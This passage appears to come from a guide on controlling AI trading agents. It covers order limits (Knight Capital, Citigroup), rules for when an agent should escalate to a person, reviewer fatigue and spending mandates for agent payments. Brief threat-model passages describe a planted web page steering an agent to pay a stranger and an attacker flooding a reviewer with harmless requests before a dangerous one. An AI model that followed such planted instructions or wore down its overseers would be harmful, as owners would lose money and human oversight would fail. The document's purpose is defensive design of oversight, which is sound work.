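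| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and independent risk staff monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Annual review | The chief executive certifies that the controls comply | Risk staff write a validation report that senior management approves |

The US rule requires a broker to have direct and exclusive control over its financial checks, so the broker can't rely on checks inside a customer's agent. RTS 6 has a similar requirement for firms that give clients direct access to a market. It also requires a firm to set limits on an algorithm's positions and orders before using the algorithm, and to test once a year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

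Neither set of rules does much to protect the owner of the $100,000 account from the agent. The US rule's financial controls limit the broker's exposure, and the owner could lose most of the account without exceeding the broker's threshold. The US rule also covers only securities, so it may not apply if the agent trades crypto or event contracts. RTS 6 places its duties on firms, not on retail customers. Retail customers therefore have to build or buy most of these controls themselves.

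### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the Market Access Rule came into force, it bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake and lost over $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

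In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

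When the market opened, the eighth server began filling 212 customer orders and kept trading after they were filled. In 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Several controls could have stopped this early, but each was missing or had no effect on orders:

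- The router didn't compare the orders it sent with the orders it had received. Another part of Knight's system knew that the customer orders were complete, but the router never got that information.
- A price limit of 9.5% didn't apply to orders received before the opening, which included all 212.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. Nothing connected the limit to the router, and Knight's final positions were over 3,000 times as large.
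- The main risk screen showed positions only after the trades. It didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high.

Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

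Knight's compliance department had concluded a year earlier that the firm's controls satisfied the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market, and had fixed only the system involved. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

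Knight's failure did not involve an AI model, but an agent that keeps retrying an order could fail in the same way. The owner of the $100,000 account can guard against this with a check that compares the total the agent has bought with the total it decided to buy. Phone alerts are not a substitute for this check, since Knight had 89 minutes of warnings before the market opened and people watching a screen afterward, and neither stopped an order.

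### What the FCA found in 2025

Firms' controls seem to have improved since then. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money and reports that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass. Firms also introduced algorithms gradually, and some started with small pilot trades.

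Most of the weaknesses were in how well firms understood and managed the controls. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked. Some firms tested too few scenarios in simulated markets. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. The same problem arises with most agents built on a language model, because the deployer can't inspect how the vendor trained the model.

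The finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is weaker than it may seem, because the FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It doesn't describe sending test orders through the firms' systems. Knight had also concluded in its paperwork that its controls were sufficient. The FCA required formal attestations of progress from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a public information request.

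### What the limits cost

Trading controls will sometimes refuse a good order or sell shares at a bad time. Suppose the account holds its maximum of $150,000 in shares when prices fall 10%. The shares are now worth $135,000 and the owner's equity is $85,000, so leverage has risen from 1.5 to 1.59. To bring it back to 1.5, the control would have to sell $7,500 of shares.

If average volatility also doubles from 1% to 2%, the permitted leverage falls to 0.75, and the agent has to sell $71,250 of its shares, more than half of them, in a falling market. Selling at prices 1% lower costs the account about $700, and it also misses much of any rebound. When many agents follow the same rule, their sales push prices down further.

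A compromise is to apply the new cap to purchases immediately and reduce existing positions over several days. Waiting is riskier with high leverage, because the broker may liquidate the account first. The owner of a highly leveraged account should therefore have the order path start selling in steps well before the account reaches the broker's liquidation threshold. If the account has no borrowed money, the order path can usually stop buying until a person decides what to do.

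Exposure caps can also block a hedge, a trade meant to offset the risk of another. Suppose the agent has a $75,000 cap, holds $60,000 of shares, and tries to bet $60,000 against an index fund to protect itself from a market fall. If the cap applies to the sum of all positions regardless of direction, the hedge would bring the total to $120,000, so the cap would block it and leave the account fully exposed.

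The order path could allow any trade that reduces risk, but this requires a definition of reduced risk that the model can't influence. The simplest definition covers only trades that shrink an existing position. It is safe but excludes the index-fund hedge. A broader definition needs an estimate of how closely the shares follow the index, and that estimate is least reliable in a crisis. An owner who expects the agent to hedge can approve specific hedging pairs in advance, with a separate cap for each.

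Stopping an agent doesn't remove the risk of the positions it already holds. A kill switch that cancels every open order also cancels the stop orders that protect those positions. If the agent has bought one stock and is about to sell another as a hedge, stopping it between the two trades leaves the first position unhedged. FIA raises the same concern about exchange services that cancel a trader's orders when the connection drops, and advises traders to decide whether cancelling would reduce their risk or add to it. Some kill switches therefore still allow orders that reduce risk.

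RTS 6 requires firms to plan other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions after a system shuts down. For the $100,000 account, the plan can fit on one page. The switch cancels all orders that would open or enlarge a position, keeps the protective stops, and sends the owner a list of holdings. The owner also needs a way to sell through the broker without the agent, and should practise using it before the agent trades real money.

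Before adding a limit, an owner can measure its effects by replaying the same market with and without it. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) does this in a simulator that records each attempted order, rejection and fill, so testers can compare the problem orders a control stops with the legitimate work it disrupts. The owner should also count how often each limit triggers in live trading. A limit that triggers every day is either too tight or a sign that the agent isn't doing what its owner tested. If a limit never triggers, the owner should occasionally send a deliberately bad order to check that it still works.

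## Deciding when a person must approve

Limits in the order path block orders that are too large or badly priced, but an agent can still make expensive mistakes with orders that pass every check. A deployer can have the agent escalate some of these orders to a person. Every review takes time and money, so the deployer needs a rule for which orders to escalate.

### The break-even probability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the simplest rule. Suppose a review costs $50 and a wrong order costs $1,000. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. Escalating is cheaper when:

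(1 − p) × 1,000 > 50, so p < 1 − 50/1,000 = 95%

In general, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost).

This version assumes the reviewer answers instantly and is never wrong. Suppose instead that the delay costs $20 in lost edge and the reviewer decides wrongly in 3% of cases, whatever the agent proposed. Escalating then costs $50 + $20 + 0.03 × $1,000 = $100, and the threshold falls to 90%.

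If the agent overstates its probabilities by 5 points, its stated threshold of 90% is really 85%. Acting on an order at 85% costs $150 on average, $50 more than a review. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 85% and 90%, the average waste is $25 an order. If 200 of every 1,000 orders fall in that range, the total waste is $5,000 per 1,000 orders. Doubling the bias quadruples the waste, because twice as many orders are affected and each wastes twice as much on average.

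An agent that is underconfident by 5 points can waste about as much money on needless reviews as an overconfident agent wastes on mistakes. But its owner sees those reviews every day, while the overconfident agent's $1,000 mistakes happen only occasionally.

### What the probability has to be about

If the deployer applied this formula to market forecasts, nearly every trade would need a person's approval. An agent that is right 55% of the time about contracts priced at 50 cents has a valuable edge, but its confidence in winning any of those trades will never reach 90%. A reviewer can't make the outcome less random either, so the deployer has to keep positions small enough that losses are affordable.

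The probability in the formula should instead be the chance that the order succeeds as defined earlier, meaning that it is authorised, correctly specified, based on current data and within the limits. An agent can assign a 55% probability to a share rising and a 99% probability to having selected the correct share. The deployer can test the second probability by comparing logged orders with the agent's instructions, without waiting to see what the market does.

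The threshold also depends on the size of the order. Suppose a mistaken order costs 5% of its value to reverse, and the costs of review, delay and reviewer error are as above:

| Order | Cost if wrong | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | Never worth escalating |
| $5,000 | $250 | 69% |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 90% |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | 95.6% |

Tight order limits save reviewers' time as well as money. With its $5,000 order limit, the $100,000 account described earlier would rarely need a review based on confidence, because an agent that is less than 69% sure it has the right order shouldn't be trading at all.

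### How models decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families decide, after making a prediction, whether to act on it or escalate. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Before each prediction, the model received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

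The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even if its accuracy were perfect. Neither size nor model family reliably predicted the threshold, and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. The prompts in this test didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong. But a deployer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt could unintentionally get far fewer escalations.

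The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments. Subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence therefore wouldn't have helped.

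Some models did better when they were given the costs of a wrong answer and of escalating to a person. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate when its estimated probability of being right is below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
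| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought Qwen3.5-9B to almost 100% correct decisions, including on the film task, which wasn't part of its training. The model learned to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare that with the cost of escalating. Without a hint, it usually made up an accuracy between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct at the same cost ratio. A line of ordinary code can do the arithmetic the model learned, so a deployer should put the comparison in the order path and use a probability estimated from the agent's tested record.

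None of these tasks involved trades. The human's answer was correct by definition, waiting carried no penalty, and most of the models were small or are now old, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a trading agent. The variation between models is the more useful finding, and it also appears on factual questions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

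Zong and colleagues then announced that a right answer would score 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, while a calibrated model that followed the rule would have got fewer than 30% wrong. Telling a model to "ask if unsure" is therefore a poor way to protect money.

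### Stable routing and missed errors

*Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* (2026) is closer to finance. It used a language model's stated uncertainty to decide which of 300 synthetic credit applications a person should review. The researchers altered the applications in four ways, from weak changes to adversarial ones, and measured how often the result flipped. Routing by the model's uncertainty produced 69% fewer flips than simple rules that sent a similar share to review.

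Stability is useful because applicants shouldn't be able to avoid review by rewording a form, but it doesn't show that the right applications go to review. A rule that selected every application with an odd reference number would be stable too, without picking out the ones that need review. The paper's stated aim is a controllable handoff, not calibration, so its results are weak evidence that stated uncertainty identifies the costly mistakes.

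Evidence from financial questions suggests that a model's confidence can identify only some of its errors. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small models on questions about company filings and asked each question eight more times. Even when all eight answers agreed with the original, 15% to 23% of the answers were wrong. For one model, Wang also compared ways of choosing the 20% of answers that a person would review. Random choice caught 20% of the errors, and the model's own assessment caught 37%. A detector trained on the model's internal activity caught 45%, but it requires access to those internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally give.

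*Pinocchio* (2026) calculates what this kind of routing might save a financial adviser. Senior reviews cost $50, junior reviews $20 and automated answers 50 cents. Routing 1,930 queries by confidence cuts the cost from $96,500 to $60,244, but 27 of the 571 automated answers are wrong. If each error cost $1,000, the errors would cancel $27,000 of the $36,256 saved. To reach 95% accuracy overall, people would still have to review about 78% of the answers.

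### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Escalation also depends on the person who approves the order, and a trading error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 shows that an expert can approve an absurd one. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a London trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

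Before continuing, the trader checked the figure that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One warning was meant to give the total value, but it showed only a message that the value couldn't be found for lack of market data. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. Hard blocks removed $248 billion of the basket. A final box then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

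Orders worth $189 billion reached the trading algorithm, which began selling the shares in small batches. Automatic controls suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 and cancelled the rest at 9:10. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

Other people also had a chance to stop the order. The team that usually monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

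The warnings failed, but the blocks and suspensions stopped most of the basket without anyone having to understand the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total since 2013, but London had no such block. The bank added one there, at $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

### What a tired reviewer is worth

The trader's behaviour resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

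The size of the effect is disputed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

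Anthropic was promoting that check as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so owners watching their own money may do better. But the result is a reason to measure how many bad orders a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches a share k of the agent's mistakes and approves everything else, a review that costs $70 including the delay is worthwhile when:

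(1 − p) × k × 1,000 > 70, so p < 1 − 0.07/k

| Share of mistakes caught | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 92% |
| 17% | 59% |
| 13.6% | 49% |
| 5% | Never worth escalating |

More reviews can make an agent less safe, because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. When the agent escalated all of its actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of its actions. The exact numbers depend on the rate of fatigue, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could plant dozens of false headlines to make a trading agent tire its reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

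### Which actions should wait for a person

In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a "human in the loop" for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. Estimates of the cost and time of review support her view. If the $100,000 account places 20 orders a day and each review costs $50, approving every order for a year would cost $250,000. The second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied closed about 136 positions a day. Checking each one for three minutes would take almost seven hours.

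The calculation is different for a few large or irreversible actions. Suppose the agent asks to send $20,000 to a new bank account. If the account is wrong, the owner may lose all of it, and waiting a day usually does no harm. With a $50 review and a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes, approval is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 99.7% likely to be right. Even if the reviewer misses mistakes as often as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is 98.2%. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to working systems.

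People also seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Part of that gap must exist because most commands are harmless, but it is still a reason to ask an owner to approve a week's strategy and its limits rather than each order.

The triggers for approval shouldn't depend on the model's confidence, because an agent that misunderstands an order may be completely sure of it. Low confidence can add a review, but high confidence should never cancel one. These are possible triggers for the $100,000 account:

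| Trigger | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase that would take a position above $10,000 | 15 minutes | The request expires |
| Two price feeds that disagree by more than 1% | 15 minutes | The agent can't buy that share |
| Three refused orders in a row | One hour | The agent opens no new positions |
| Recent forecasts that have turned out unusually badly | One day | New positions stay at half size |
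| A restart after the loss limit or kill switch has stopped trading | No limit | Trading stays stopped |
| A new instrument, or a change to a limit, the prompt or the model | No limit | The old settings remain |
| A withdrawal to a new account | No limit | The money stays where it is |

The third trigger comes from Claude Code, which returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. The fourth is needed because *When Alpha Breaks* found that a model can fail in a calm market. Citigroup had also introduced a trigger based on the type of order. After a 2018 error cost it $2.7 million, it told its regulator that traders would need a senior desk head's approval to send orders with no price limit.

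### What the reviewer sees, and what happens if nobody answers

The reviewer should see figures that the order path calculated, not the model's description of them. The most important are the order's total value, its share of the account, the position it would create and how the order compares with the agent's usual ones. A one-line warning that the sale was 7,600 times larger than intended would have been more useful to Citigroup's trader than 711 warnings. If a price or total is missing, the order path should disable the approval button.

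The reviewer should see the model's explanation last, after looking at the order, because a plausible reason can distract from a wrong quantity. Rejecting or shrinking the order should take no more effort than approving it, and no button should approve several unrelated requests at once. The reviewer also needs a way to stop the agent, since a strange order may be one of many.

An approval should be valid only for a set time and near a stated price. A share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 0.4% in 15 minutes, so by the time the reviewer responds, the trade may be at a different price from the one the agent proposed. After the approval, the order path should check every limit again and cancel the request if the price has moved by more than, say, 0.5%.

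If nobody answers an approval request, the default should be whatever adds no risk. For a purchase, that means not buying. Citigroup's suspended orders worked this way, staying on hold until someone released them. But doing nothing is dangerous when a leveraged account is close to liquidation, so orders that only shrink a position shouldn't wait for approval. Owners who let an agent trade overnight especially need these defaults, because nobody will answer until morning.

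### Sixty requests in a crash

A reviewer who needs three minutes for each case can handle the few requests of a normal day. But if 60 arrived at once when the market fell, each with a 15-minute limit, the reviewer would answer five and the other 55 would expire. The defaults would determine what happens in more than 90% of the cases, so the owner should test them by running the crash replays described earlier with no reviewer present.

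Grouping requests by cause can shorten the queue. If one fall in the market triggered all 60 requests, the reviewer can answer a single question, such as whether the agent may keep buying today. The system should sort the remaining requests by the amount of money at risk. Citigroup's monitoring system in 2018 didn't rank its alerts by size, and staff worked through them one after another.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A bank can call in another desk, provided that desk understands the alerts, which Citigroup's covering desk apparently didn't. An individual owner has no backup reviewer, so the agent should stop opening positions as soon as requests reach the owner's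 maximum.

Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers notice them. The owner of the $100,000 account could have a program insert 20 wrong orders over a few months. The order path would be set to block them even if the owner approved them. If the owner catches 18, the catch rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the owner catches only three, the approval step provides little protection, and the account needs tighter automatic limits or fewer approval requests.

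## Authorising automated spending

Most of an agent's orders and payments go through without a person reviewing them, so the owner has to decide in advance what the agent may spend. A spending mandate records that decision. It specifies the principal (the person whose money it is), the purpose, the permitted sellers or assets, the maximum per transaction and per period, the expiry date, and how the principal can revoke it. An instruction like "Buy whatever data you need" leaves out nearly all of this. With a full mandate, ordinary code can check whether a $9.50 payment to a given data vendor is allowed, however sure the model is that it needs the data.

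### Who proposes, approves, pays and holds the keys

An agent that proposes a payment doesn't need the power to approve or send it, or access to the password or key that moves the money. If a planted web page causes an agent without these permissions to try to pay a stranger, the agent can only propose the payment.

FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes software in which a model proposes orders from a snapshot of the portfolio and current prices. A risk gate checks each order, Robinhood reviews those that pass, and the software places them only if its deployment settings allow it. The owner has to switch on live trading for each agent separately, so connecting a brokerage account doesn't give every agent access to it.

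The owner also has to keep control of the spending limits. Circle, a digital-currency company, lets owners of its agent wallets set caps per transaction, day, week and month, and confirms each change with a code sent by email. Coinbase's agent wallet uses an emailed code for signing in, according to the documentation of Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. An emailed code gives little protection if the agent can read its owner's inbox, so the code should go to an address or device that the agent can't access.

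### Robinhood's account and card

Robinhood limits an outside trading agent mainly by letting it trade only in a dedicated account. The customer can also disconnect the agent at any time. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history. Someone who manipulates the agent could get it to leak this information, even from accounts where it can't trade.

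Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating, placing and cancelling an order. The agent can call all of them, so having separate tools doesn't divide these powers. Dividing them requires the customer's approval, or software between the agent and Robinhood.

The company's credit card for agents works differently. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent navigates to a shop's checkout by itself and then fetches a virtual card number. The customer must either approve each purchase in the app or set a monthly limit. The agent can see this card's transactions and settings but nothing else in the customer's accounts.

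Because the agent holds a working card number, a fake shop that fools it could try to charge the card up to its monthly limit if approvals are off. Stripe, a payments company, instead uses tokens that let an agent start a purchase without seeing the card details, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*.

### Coinbase's limits and wallets

In November 2026, Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, introduced three limits for agents that trade through customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that customers can cap each trade, cap the total traded over 24 hours, and stop the agent once a portfolio has lost a set percentage. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that only the customer's own login can change them. The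 automatic stop may prevent the agent from selling, in which case the customer has to close losing positions by hand.

A week later, Coinbase launched a ChatGPT plugin that shows the customer a confirmation card before any order, edit or cancellation. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT* notes that an older custom connection between the two services didn't ask for approval of each trade, so a customer who wants to approve every trade should check that the older connection is off. However, asking for confirmation before a cancellation can delay withdrawing a bad order.

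Coinbase also offers crypto wallets for agents. Its *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes spending caps per session and per transaction, and private keys that never enter the model's prompt. A private key is the secret that authorises transfers from a wallet. The model can't leak a key it never receives, but it can still initiate transfers through the wallet. A session cap limits total spending only if the agent can't open new sessions on its own.

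Agents with these wallets can send USDC, a token worth about a dollar, to other people's addresses. On Robinhood, agents can trade crypto but not transfer it, according to Finder. The difference matters because nobody can normally reverse a blockchain transfer. Coinbase screens transactions for compliance, but such screening can't detect that a payment is going to the wrong recipient if that recipient is innocent. An owner whose agent can send crypto needs a short list of approved addresses.

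### Signed permissions

A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the cardholder wanted it. Mastercard's Agent Pay addresses this with agentic tokens, which carry the cardholder's permissions and limits and identify the agent that made each payment. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes as a tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, instructions and transaction. The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* reports that 99% of card issuers can support agentic tokens. That figure doesn't show how many use them, and Mastercard was still running pilots in several regions.

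Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open specification for a similar record. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, is now developing it further. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that list the user's constraints, such as a budget and permitted payment methods. They include the agent's public key, which others can use to check its signature, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
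2. A trusted screen, run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the constraints to the user, who signs them.
3. The merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the user's constraints, and the merchant checks the purchase. Both have to use ordinary code.
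6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, including when they refuse.

The signatures show which constraints the user approved, what the merchant offered and what was accepted with the agent's key, but not whether the agent understood the user. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent turns a request into constraints. Suppose a user asks for live options prices, and the agent drafts a mandate for "options data, up to $10". The user signs it without noticing that "live" is missing, and the agent buys prices that are 15 minutes old, which are useless for trading even though every signature is valid.

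The record can also be weaker than a user's signature. AP2 allows approved agent providers to vouch for the agent's key in place of the user, and a dispute may then depend on whether the provider recorded the user's wishes correctly. PayPal describes AP2's mandates as "dispute-grade evidence", but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how long the parties must keep the records.

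To prevent an agent from using a single $10 permission at 50 shops, AP2 allows it to present an open mandate again only after it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. But AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, even though the specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the payment credential receives the payment requests, so it should enforce the rule itself by refusing the second one.

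| Design | What the agent can do alone | What the owner controls | What the records can establish | What they leave unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood trading account | Trade with the account's balance, if approvals are off | Funding, approvals and disconnection | Which orders the agent placed | Whether the orders matched the owner's wishes |
| Robinhood credit card | Buy from shops within the monthly limit, if approvals are off | The limit, approvals and deletion of the card | Which shops charged the card, and how much | Why the agent made a purchase |
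| Coinbase account | Trade within the caps, where no approval applies | The caps, and restarting after a stop | Which trades took place | Whether the strategy was what the owner wanted |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Pay within the token's limits | Permissions and limits | The cardholder, the agent and the recorded instructions | Whether the instructions captured what the cardholder meant |
| AP2 | Sign a purchase that fits an open mandate | The constraints and their expiry | The signed constraints, the checkout and the receipts | Whether the agent understood the request |

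Robinhood also told customers at launch that its support team could help with disputes by reviewing what they had asked an agent to do and what the agent did. But conversations with an outside agent take place on another company's platform, so customers should keep a copy of their instructions.

### Why a trade needs a different mandate

A trade normally stands, because the person on the other side bought or sold in good faith at the market price. The owner can reverse the position only by making another trade at whatever the price is by then, whereas a shopper can often return a wrong item and a cardholder can dispute a charge.

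A purchase has a known price, so a cap on the payment caps the loss. With a trade, the payment and the possible loss can be very different. Suppose an agent puts up $1,000 for a leveraged position of $5,000. If the price drops 25% before the broker can close the position, the loss is $1,250, which is $250 more than the agent put up. A cap of $1,000 per transaction wouldn't have prevented this if it counted only the money the agent put up.

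A cap on total trading does not directly limit how much money is at risk. An agent that buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares five times in a day has traded $10,000, though it never had more than $1,000 at risk. The cap helps limit fees and runaway loops, but a mandate for trades must also limit the size of positions and how much they could lose in a sudden fall.

Robinhood's separate account strictly limits losses only for assets that can't lose more than they cost. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Finder reports that agents can't place orders that combine several options, which rules out many of these strategies. But at launch, Robinhood said it planned to add futures. A customer whose agent gains access to futures should check whether the agent can lose more than the account holds.

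### The agent's own bills

An agent spends money even when it doesn't trade, because data and language model calls cost money. Robinhood's in-app agents can use paid data services, nine of which have listed prices from $5 to $30 a month. All nine would cost $103 a month, or $1,236 a year. That is 1.2% of a $100,000 account but 73% of the $1,700 in an average agentic account. One $10 subscription would cost the smaller account 7% a year. Robinhood offers a free first month for each service, and one OpenAI model is free until the end of 2026, so a trial run in late 2026 would cost less than later use.

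Some agents can also find and buy data by themselves. The tools that Base lists for Coinbase's wallet include a search for services that accept x402, a method of making small payments to websites automatically. Suppose the agent managing the $100,000 account spent about $8 a day on data and model calls during paper trading. Its owner could write this mandate:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The owner of the account |
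| Purpose | Data and model calls for trading US shares |
| Permitted sellers | Three data vendors and one model provider |
| Maximum per payment | $10 |
| Maximum per day | $40 |
| Maximum per week | $120 |
| Maximum in total | $300 |
| Expiry | 30 days after the owner signs |
| Revocation | The owner's app, or automatically if the payment records don't match |

Now suppose a fault makes the agent buy the same $9.50 report every ten minutes. Each payment goes to a permitted seller and is below the $10 maximum. The agent makes 144 such payments a day, and the result after 30 days depends on which other caps are in force:

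| Caps in force | Payments | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per payment | 4,320 | $41,040.00 |
| The same, plus $40 a day | 120 | $1,140.00 |
| The same, plus $120 a week | 56 | $532.00 |
| The same, plus $300 in total | 31 | $294.50 |

With only the per-payment limit, the agent would spend two fifths of the account without breaking a rule. The daily cap stops it after four payments a day, the weekly cap stops it after 12 a week, and the total cap stops it permanently. The agent can lose at most $300 under this mandate, whether the cause is a loop, an attacker or a mistake the agent was confident about.

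The caps work only if the software counts spending correctly. A daily cap that resets at midnight can allow nearly $80 in the few minutes around midnight, so the limit should cover the previous 24 hours. If the agent sends two requests at the same moment, both can be approved against the same remaining budget. The software should therefore check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. The cost of a model call is known only afterwards, so the software should reserve the maximum possible cost and then release what wasn't spent.

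The caps also have to cover all of an owner's agents together. Ten agents with separate mandates like this one could spend $3,000 in total. The total shouldn't renew automatically, because the renewal is the owner's chance to ask whether the data is worth its price. At $8 a day, the agent spends $2,920 a year, so it has to earn an extra 2.9% on the $100,000 to cover its bills.

### Checking what the agent actually spent

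Reconciliation means comparing separate records of the same transactions. The owner needs the agent's log of what it tried to do, the payment software's log of what it approved, and the statement from the bank, broker or wallet provider. A separate program should fetch the statement using a read-only login. If the agent fetched it, the same mistake about its payments could appear in both its log and its copy of the statement.

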